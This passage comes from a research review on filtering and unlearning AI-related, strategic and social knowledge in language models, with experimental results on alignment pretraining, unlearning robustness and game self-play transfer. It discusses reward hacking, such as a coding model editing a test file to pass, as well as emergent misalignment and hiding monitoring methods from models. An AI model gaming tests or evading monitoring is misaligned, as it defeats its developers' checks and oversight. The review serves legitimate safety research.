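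Combining the filter with the good examples lowered the rate on the first set from 9% to 4%, but most of that advantage disappeared after post-training. When a prompt told the models that they were AI assistants, the model with both treatments chose badly 11% of the time, and the model with only the examples did so 12% of the time. Builders can apparently get most of the improvement in behaviour by adding text, without the drawbacks of an exclusion.

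But Millidge also wanted to keep models from knowing how their overseers monitor them, and good examples can't do that, however many there are. Tice and colleagues agree that filtering may still be worthwhile for detailed discussions of monitoring methods, which could help a model infer when someone is reading its reasoning. That exclusion would be much narrower than the one they tested and would presumably reduce the model's competence much less.

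The improvement in behaviour may also be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment using 230,000 of the machine-written documents and a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy of the model on documents about AI systems behaving well, another on documents about them behaving badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

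The copies ranked as expected on the two-choice questions, with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. But in most tests of ordinary conversation, the copy trained on writing about bad AI did about as well as the copy trained on writing about good AI, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests that involved carrying out tasks, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

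OpenAI suggests that reading about failures of either kind may make them more salient to a model and so help it learn good behaviour faster in later training. The experiment removed no text, so it does not repeat the filtering half of the earlier study. But if bad examples do so little lasting harm, removing them probably has little lasting benefit. The reason for excluding AI as a topic would then have to be to keep the model ignorant of its overseers' methods.

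### Costs outside the benchmarks

In online discussion of their paper, a member of Tice's team said that they did not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI, mainly because a filtered model's judgement about AI would probably become dramatically worse. The model would be less useful for alignment research and for advising governments and the public about the risks of advanced AI. As AI affects more kinds of work, this loss would extend beyond specialists. For instance, a task AI planning a hospital's computer systems would need to know what other AI systems can do and how they fail.

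Another researcher in the discussion thought that a model without this text would lack the context to recognise bad conduct by an AI. Such a filter removes most of what people have written about which AI actions are acceptable. One example of bad conduct is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. A coding model might discover that it can pass by editing the test file. If it has read about reward hacking, it can tell that its developers would object, or that they have excused the trick in this one setting. A model that has read nothing about reward hacking might find the trick less often, but once it was rewarded for the trick, it would have less reason to correct itself and might draw a broader and worse lesson about how to behave.

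Tice and colleagues found a small sign of this problem with a personality questionnaire. In one item, a human asks an AI whether it is all right to destroy someone's business in revenge, and the model picks from four replies, two of them malicious. Before post-training, the filtered model showed more of the negative traits than the unfiltered one, and its scores were closer to random choice. Tice and colleagues think it probably had not learned well how an AI system should behave. Post-training removed most of the differences, so developers can apparently teach a model to handle such familiar questions later, but its behavior would be harder to fix in situations that post-training does not cover.

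### Experiments with toxic text

Experiments on insults and hate speech provide more evidence that leaving material out of training makes a model harder to correct. Many developers filter out such text so that models will not produce it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether including some of it in training makes it easier to stop a model from producing it afterwards.

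Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. To a first approximation, each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and developers can suppress a concept by pushing the activity the other way, a technique called steering. A network has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its overlap with its closest neighbour:

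entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of concept i. The value is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it is parallel to one of them. If toxicity and sarcasm had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the network one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units away from sarcasm. In a tiny network with twelve concepts and four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement decreased as their share of the data grew.

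Li and colleagues then trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus 0% to 25% from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The table gives the toxicity of the models' replies to a standard set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
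| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every kind of correction. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost less of its general ability to predict text. Strong steering damaged that ability more in the 4chan model than in the clean one, and the benefit of steering began to shrink when more than 10% of the training text came from 4chan. A small share of 4chan text helped in this experiment, but Li and colleagues do not claim that 10% would be right for other models.

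*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with harmful requests. The researchers scored web text for safety and trained models of 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. After safety training and then some ordinary training in mathematics, the model trained on all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model trained on only the safest text. When the researchers kept the safest text and added unsafe documents rewritten to explain the harm, the rate fell to 33.6%. Also adding examples of refusals and lessons about why certain acts are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

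Rewriting documents preserves much of the information that excluding them would remove, so it is attractive for teaching a model to behave well but useless for keeping it ignorant of a subject. The documents about well-behaved AI also convey some of that information, since they often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it.

Medical filtering had the opposite effect on refusals. Rathi and Radford's models learned to decline medical questions more readily when they had never trained on medical words. Rathi and Radford argue that the two findings are compatible, because a model that has never learned medical words can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic remarks consist mostly of words that also appear elsewhere in the training data, so the model has to understand what makes them toxic.

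Knowledge of AI seems to have both characteristics. Its technical terms are distinctive, so builders could probably teach a filtered model to decline questions about neural networks. But misleading an overseer or gaming a test can look like ordinary office work, so a model cannot recognise it by vocabulary. Excluding the whole topic might therefore make it easy to keep the AI from discussing the subject but hard to correct the AI when it misbehaves.

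In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained throughout on extra stories about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action 51% of the time before post-training, more often than the unfiltered model. After post-training, under a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, its rate was 21%, compared with 28% for the filtered model and 34% for the unfiltered one. But other models that were given such stories only near the end of pretraining had rates above 40% after post-training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference, and each condition was run only once, so it is too early to conclude that such stories help.

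Exposure can also make later failures worse. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as careless medical advice, sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied this in small models and an artificial world where the researchers controlled all the training data. As they increased the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, the spread of bad behaviour from a difficult task to other tasks, relative to its strength on the original task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. But removing discussion of AI does not appear to prevent emergent misalignment in language models. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, it appeared in all of them, including the filtered one.

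## Unlearning experiments: removing knowledge from a trained model

Developers can filter a topic out of the training data only if they choose the topic before training. Those who choose later can try unlearning, which usually costs far less than training a new model. But the model's knowledge of the topic shares weights with much of what it needs to keep, so removing the topic may damage other abilities. The removal may also be superficial.

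### Two ways to make a model forget

The simplest method runs training backwards. In ordinary training, a program adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on text from the forget domain. Used alone, it can ruin the whole model, so researchers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain domain. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined loss as

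loss = −(loss on the forget domain) + α × (loss on the retain domain)

The program lowers this total, which makes the model worse at the forget domain while keeping it good at the retain domain. α sets how strongly training protects the retain domain, with no protection at α = 0.

The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the loss from 0.7 to 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches 0. The method therefore has no natural end point, so researchers have to decide when to stop.

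Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, appeared in 2024 and became a standard point of comparison. It changes the model's internal activity instead of training directly on its answers:

loss = ‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + α × ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text

Here h is the activity at one chosen layer while the model reads a token, and h₀ is the activity the original model would have had there. The arrow u points in a random direction, and c sets its length. When the model reads about the forget domain, training pushes h towards this arrow, so the later layers receive a meaningless signal. When the model reads anything else, training holds h at h₀.

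Each choice of settings produces a model with some degree of forgetting and some damage to its other abilities. Researchers plot forgetting against damage and keep the results that no other setting beats on both. The line through these results is the trade-off curve, which shows the least damage a method can do at each level of forgetting. Methods and models are comparable only at the same level of forgetting, since a method that removes almost nothing will always look harmless.

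### Models that store biology more or less separately

Researchers had long suspected that unlearning does more collateral damage when the forget and retain domains are entangled, meaning they share internal structure in the network. Earlier tests used the same model throughout and varied the text or the unlearning method, so those changes, rather than entanglement, could have caused the results. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead varied the model while keeping the text and methods fixed.

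Researchers trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia. To vary how separately the models stored biology, they used selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns from biology articles to a small reserved part of the network. They applied it for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model. They then left the reserved part in place so that the models would still know biology.

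To check the separation, Wybitul and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity on passages from different domains. By all three distance measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as masking increased. The largest increase in distance came between 40% and 60% masking, which split the suite into three less separated models and three more separated ones.

The experiments used three unlearning methods on every model. The first was a version of gradient ascent that concentrates on the words a model predicts most confidently, and the second was RMU. The third, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain domain while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. Its loss does not use any biology text, so it damages any knowledge that training on the retain domain does not restore.

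The table compares the most separated models with the one that had no masking. In each case, unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, so the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

| Unlearning method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
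| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear pattern |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times lower | slightly lower |

The results for gradient ascent are the clearest. The margins of error overlap for weight divergence, so that result is weak evidence by itself. RMU did so little damage that a fourfold reduction hardly matters in practice, and one of the less separated models did as well under RMU as the more separated ones.

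The adjacent subjects were medicine, chemistry and earth science. Performance fell more on these than on the retained subjects because the adjacent subjects are closest to biology, and because none of the methods trained on them to preserve performance.

This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, because neither the text nor the unlearning method can explain the differences between the models. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Masking alters how a model trains and may have changed other properties that also make unlearning easier. They conclude that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage, possibly among others. They also trained only one model for each degree of masking, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gaps, though probably not a trend that appears under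 three methods.

Wybitul and colleagues used small models and measured damage by how well the models predicted text, so the factor of four is weak evidence of how much a large model would lose. The mechanism is more likely to hold in large models. If shared structure causes the damage, removing social reasoning should do more damage than removing biology, to the extent that a model uses social reasoning in more of its work. Builders could try to separate a topic during training, but they would need to label much of its text in advance, and they could then filter out that text instead.

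### Which facts survive

Connections within the forget domain also affect what unlearning removes. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied knowledge of the Harry Potter novels and of US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject they drew a graph that linked the people, places and events mentioned together in the source text. They then scored each question by the names in it:

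score = sum over the names of (times mentioned) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central figure)

A question that mentions a central character and a minor character two steps away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. This score measures how well connected the question is in the source text, whereas Wybitul and colleagues measured what two domains share inside the network.

Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer high-scoring questions correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trained the models to give generic continuations in place of the facts, weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Another method, gradient ascent, made the correlations negative for every combination of model and subject, with values between −0.14 and −0.25.

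The proposed explanation is that the generic answers hide the facts but leave the routes to them intact, so a well-connected fact can still be recovered through many routes. Gradient ascent damages the routes. Because a well-connected fact shares its routes with many other facts in the forget domain, it is damaged each time the method targets one of them.

To test whether the relationship was causal, Shah and colleagues rewrote questions to raise or lower their scores, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill. Raising low scores increased correct answers from 11% to 69% in the models trained on generic answers, but reduced them from 13% to 4% in the models trained with gradient ascent. A more specific question may be easier, which could explain the increase but not the decrease. The experiment changed the wording of questions rather than how a model stores a fact,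 so it is weaker evidence than the Wikipedia experiment about entanglement in the network.

Shah and colleagues also tried to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using the score, the unlearning method, the model's size, and the subject and style of the question. Their three statistical models were right 76% to 78% of the time on new questions. However, the unlearned models answered only about 20% of questions correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right about 80% of the time for them. The statistical models ranked a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one 80% to 83% of the time, which is a better measure of how well they predict. Such predictions could help builders decide which facts to check after unlearning, but could not certify that a fact was gone.

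The loss of a fact was not always obvious from the answers. In the original models, well-connected questions were less likely than others to produce fabricated answers, but after gradient ascent they were more likely to. Builders who exclude a topic this way may get an AI that fabricates answers most often about the parts of the topic that people mention most.

### Removing a fact and everything that implies it

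A model that has lost a fact may still be able to deduce it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues give an example in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), where a model must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, it can deduce the answer. Wu and colleagues call unlearning "deep" only if the remaining facts no longer imply the target. Kernel contraction in logic meets the same requirement by removing at least one belief from every set that implies the conclusion.

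They invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules such as "a husband's child is also the wife's child". They trained four language models on the facts and then tried to remove one family relationship at a time, repeating this for 55 relationships. For each target they looked for minimal sets of facts, meaning sets whose removal blocks every deduction and from which nothing can be left out. They used two measures:

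recall = facts removed from the minimal set / all facts in the set

accuracy = facts kept outside the set / all facts outside the set

Where several minimal sets existed, they used the one that the unlearning method had covered best.

Removing only the target caused little loss of other facts. But when Wu and colleagues required a recall of at least 0.8, even the best combination of method and model, gradient ascent on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, reached an average accuracy of only 0.77. The model lost about 160 of the 700 facts unnecessarily in the removal of one relationship. A recall of 0.8 may not be enough, because the target could still be deduced from the part of the minimal set that remains.

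Unlearning did the most damage to facts close to the target. In the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The larger models did somewhat better overall than the two models with about 1.5 billion weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that unlearning removes the right facts more accurately in models that better represent how facts are connected.

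Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, applied the same idea to much larger models, using facts from the Harry Potter novels that the models already knew. For each of 100 target facts, they searched for chains of other facts that imply it. For example, if Arthur is the father of both Ron and Ginny Weasley, Ron and Ginny must be siblings. They compared removing only the targets, removing every fact on the chains, and removing a "minimum cut". This is the set of facts that breaks every chain they found and in which the model has the least total confidence. In the Weasley example, it would include one of the two facts about Arthur but not the other.

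The table gives the results for gradient ascent. The forgetting score measures how thoroughly unlearning broke the chains, and the column for nearby facts shows how often the model still gave its original answer. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting | Nearby facts | MMLU | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
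| | Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| | All chains | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| | Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | All chains | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Removing all the chains from Gemma gave a perfect forgetting score, but only because the score counts a wrong answer as forgetting. The model had lost its nearby facts and scored zero on the reasoning test. Since guessing usually earns some marks, a score of zero suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers. Yet its MMLU score fell by only two points. MMLU is also the main evidence that filtering does little harm, so this case shows the risk of relying on it alone.

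The minimum cut avoided the collapse, but in Gemma it left much of the supporting knowledge intact. It also became less effective as the list of targets grew. In Qwen, the forgetting score averaged over five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, which is still far fewer facts than a whole topic contains. The score may have fallen because the search missed more of the chains.

Chains of inference about fictional families are short, and a builder can cut them without affecting anything important. A builder can't do the same with game theory, because its results follow from ordinary mathematics.

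### How much came back in 2024

Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning deletes facts or only hides them. It works as follows:

1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining cannot teach the model the facts in the test, because they are independent of the ones it trains on. If the model can suddenly answer, the answers must still have been in its weights. The result is a recovery rate:

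recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The experiments mainly used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with retain training, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning was allowed to reduce accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5%. This rate is the recovered accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so it includes lucky guesses on the four-option questions. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of its accuracy above chance had returned.

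Unlearning did not remove the excluded knowledge even when it severely damaged the model's competence. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

Invented birthdays learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. Their recovery rate was below 35% under gradient ascent and training on wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also used invented facts from fine-tuning, so their results may understate how hard it is to remove knowledge acquired in pretraining.

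The test works only for facts that are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger note that it cannot assess a skill such as coding, because practising some coding problems teaches a model to solve others. The same is true of bargaining and anticipating an opponent. If a model regained one of these skills after retraining on examples, the test could not show whether the skill had survived unlearning or been learned again.

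### Why the facts returned, and what newer methods change

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, traced the problem to unlearning that disrupts general concepts as well as the target fact. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways, such as forgetting the fact or forgetting what a capital is. They found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Retraining on other capitals would then repair the general concept and restore the fact about Paris.

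If so, collateral damage and the return of removed facts have the same cause. Sondej and Yang looked at 50 unlearning runs and found that forgetting survived retraining if it happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining could usually reverse later forgetting. Their method finds the patterns of internal activity that are common across many texts and leaves them out when calculating the weight update, so the update mainly affects patterns specific to the unwanted fact.

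Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, combined this with a method of their own and repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. The original model scored 65.1% on MMLU, and guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Facts removed | Method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
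|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| | Newer combination | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Cyberattacks | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| | Newer combination | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| Dates of events | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| | Newer combination | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

RMU and the newer combination look similar immediately after unlearning. Retraining then restores most of the knowledge that RMU removed, while a model treated with the newer combination still scores near chance. Removing biology with RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 20 points, compared with less than one point for the combination. Removal can therefore be more durable without a greater loss of competence, at least for isolated facts.

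Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for how much of a change retraining reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

Here T is the number of retraining steps, c is a constant, and σ² measures how much the model's activity varies in a given direction. Directions with a large σ² are shared by many texts. If retraining reverses 90% of a change in such a direction, the same retraining reverses only about 2% of a change in a direction where σ² is a hundred times smaller. Older methods mostly change the shared directions, so the newer method concentrates on the others.

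*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that resistance to retraining depends on which weights unlearning moves rather than how far it moves them.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) keeps existing unlearning losses and changes only the rule for updating the weights. Throughout retraining, the model unlearned with one of those losses stayed close to a model that had never seen the removed data.

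These successes concern facts. Sondej and Yang warn that their method is not ready for tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking, because the patterns behind a tendency are often common across many texts, and the method is designed to leave common patterns intact. Strategic and social reasoning probably depend on common patterns too, so such a method would also leave intact the abilities that the builders wanted to remove.

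### Hiding and deletion

Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of deletion. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A model has truly lost this fact if its weights after unlearning would have been no different, apart from chance, had the year been 1949. In symbols, the information that the weights carry about the answer must be zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer. The definition concerns the weights, so a model's good behaviour cannot prove that the model meets the definition.

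Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They took a model that knew English and Korean and trained it to imitate one that had learned only English, until the two gave almost identical outputs on text in both languages. When they then trained both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model, so it must have kept some of its old ability. A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

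Builders can use this to turn hiding into something closer to deletion. They first suppress the knowledge with ordinary unlearning and then train a new network to imitate the result. Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version that partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting afresh:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α removes more hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the model. β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest, the method resisted retraining about as well as perfect filtering, using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train from scratch. A mild version lowered the MMLU score of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, by 4.88% on average. The researchers think this loss was partly due to a very short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

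Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not always require deletion. A task AI that does one short job with fixed weights might be safe enough with knowledge it cannot easily reach. Hiding knowledge instead of deleting it is riskier if the AI keeps learning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes a small network in which training on unrelated material brought back an erased concept, because the training moved the weights back along the path the erasure had taken. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, did not regain the missing knowledge when they were later trained on Wikipedia.

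Copying a model into a new network also has a limit, because the copy learns whatever the original's answers show. English answers contain almost no Korean, so the new network had little to learn it from. But almost every helpful reply shows an understanding of what people want, so a copy trained on such replies would probably acquire that understanding again.

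## Tests of how far strategic and social reasoning overlap with general reasoning

Filtering and unlearning remove facts more reliably than ways of thinking, so the competence a model loses when a topic is excluded depends partly on how much of the topic is fact and how much is skill. A topic is factual to the extent that people cannot work it out for themselves, as with the year the World Health Organization began, and a skill to the extent that they get better at it by practising on something else. Most topics are a mixture. Students learn the technical terms and named results of game theory from textbooks, but a market trader who has never opened one may be very good at guessing how far a rival will cut prices.

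No published study appears to have removed game theory, decision theory or theory of mind from a model's training data. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) proposes, as future work, testing which kinds of pretraining text improve theory of mind. The closest thing to a direct test is the removal of writing about AI from training data. The evidence on the other topics is indirect. Researchers have trained models on strategic games to see whether their mathematics improves, damaged the weights that matter for theory of mind, compared models on decision theory, and studied people who lost one kind of reasoning after a brain injury.

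### Practising games and improving at mathematics

If strategic and general reasoning use the same mechanisms, practice at one should improve the other. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play against themselves in three simple zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, and a trading game called Simple Negotiation.

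Even in Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, a player benefits from estimating how the opponent behaves. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and either may then bet one more chip. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips if the opponent is bluffing with the jack, and loses two if the opponent has the king. If p is the chance of a bluff, calling is worth an average of 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 chips, so it is better than folding when p is above one quarter. If the opponent always bets with the king, p reaches one quarter when they also bet with the jack one time in three.

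In training, a single model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and nothing until the game was over. Some seats are better than others, because moving first helps in noughts and crosses, so the training program compared each result with the average for that game and seat:

advantage = result − average result for that game and seat

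The program updated the average after every game by adding 5% of the latest result to 95% of the old average. If the first player's average is 0.4, a win for that player gives an advantage of 0.6 and a loss gives −1.4. A positive advantage made the model more likely to reason and play that way again.

The training included no mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues gave the models six mathematics tests and two general ones, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). For comparison, some models learned by imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table shows average percentage scores.

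| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. The gains were large in the three base models, which had only been pretrained, and small in the two that had already had further training. Training on games may therefore have brought out much the same ability as other training does.

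Other runs kept the games but replaced the opponent. A model that played against random moves collapsed. One that played against a fixed model from Google improved less than one trained by self-play, although its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses, whereas in self-play the opponent improves too. Both runs taught the rules, so knowing them can't explain the full gain from self-play.

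To find out what had carried over from games to mathematics, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Neither habit requires an opponent. For example, a poker player uses case analysis to compare folding with calling, and a mathematician uses it to check an equation for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

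Writing out the reasoning at all also seems to matter. Without the separate averages for each seat, the models gradually stopped reasoning and gave only their moves, and their mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12%.

### How far the gains hold up

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL with its published code on Qwen3-4B-Base as a comparison for their own method. The average on the same eight tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original. Half of the gain came from one mathematics test, and the score on another fell from 50% to 45%. Some of these tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so a five-point change can come from two questions. Feng and colleagues also report about 30 GPU-hours of training, compared with roughly 200 in the original, which might explain some of the difference. The rerun confirms an effect but makes its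 size doubtful.

Part of such a gain can also be a matter of where a model writes its answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, whose scores on other subjects had risen too. Scoring programs often look for the answer inside a marked box. Before training, many models gave the right answer in an ordinary sentence, where the program missed it. Lyu scored the same outputs again with a program that accepts a stated answer in either place, and calculated

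format share = (reported gain − gain with the second program) / reported gain

On one science test, the reported gain was 30.6 points, but it was only 9.8 points with the second program, so 68% of the reported gain was due to format. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion weights and three multiple-choice tests, the share due to format was 82%. In one pair with 32 billion weights, trained by a different recipe, almost none of the gain was due to format.

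Lyu did not test models trained on games, but Feng and colleagues used a self-play prompt that requires the final move in the same kind of box. Formatting is mainly a concern for multiple-choice tests, because the models in Lyu's study already boxed nearly all their answers in ordinary mathematics. If the same was true of the models in SPIRAL, the doubtful gains are those on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Even if both gains came entirely from formatting, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base would still have risen by almost 8 points.

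*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random raised its score on one mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found with a Llama model. One proposed explanation is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model did so in 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and other explanations involve details of the training algorithm or the strength of the starting model.

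This probably does not account for SPIRAL's gains. When the models played against random moves, their rewards were partly random and training collapsed. Octothinker, which is not a Qwen model, also gained 8 points. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains the random-reward results by arguing that training, even with random rewards, can make an ability more usable if the model can already produce the right behaviour some of the time. This may also apply to SPIRAL, whose models had all been pretrained on ordinary text, including whatever that text teaches about strategy. Their gains show that game practice can bring out reasoning in such a model, but not how well a model would reason if its builders had withheld strategic text from the start.

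### Why transfer does not make games necessary

Learning chess might make someone a better planner, but many people plan well without having played. Similarly, training on a game that improves a model's mathematics may be only one of several ways to develop that ability. Excluding the game would weaken the model's mathematics only if the other ways were unavailable or less effective.

Training that involves no bargaining or bluffing can also improve general reasoning. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each on 100 tasks of one kind: games, mathematics problems or programming problems. The games were single-player puzzles, arcade games and exploration tasks. On 3,100 new reasoning problems, the untrained model scored 56.0%, the programming copy 59.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the games copy 63.5%.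 The games copy's lead over the mathematics copy was small but probably real (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0 points). Results on harder mathematics and on software engineering were inconclusive.

Feng and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. When they trained their own method on one game at a time, the average over the eight tests was 40.7% with noughts and crosses, 40.4% with negotiation and 42.0% with Kuhn poker. In noughts and crosses, both players can see everything, and a program can play perfectly without considering what its opponent believes. If the gain came from reasoning about other players' beliefs, training on negotiation should have produced a much higher average than training on noughts and crosses.

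Their method rests on a similar idea. GPT-4 scores how abstract the reasoning in each game is, and training gives more weight to games with high scores. One criterion is whether the reasoning would still make sense if "king" were replaced by "option A". "The king usually wins, so I should bet" fails, while listing the cases and comparing their expected results passes. With all three games, this weighting raised the average to 43.3%, well above the rerun of SPIRAL. The game reasoning that helps elsewhere therefore seems to be the reasoning least specific to games.

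Skill at the games themselves is narrower. *GameSmith* (2026) trains models on a larger set of machine-made games and compares them with models trained on SPIRAL's three games, testing both on new variants. The SPIRAL-trained models won 51.0% of negotiation games against a standard opponent but only 18.4% of games on a grid. *GameSmith*'s models won 48.7% and 40.6%, respectively.

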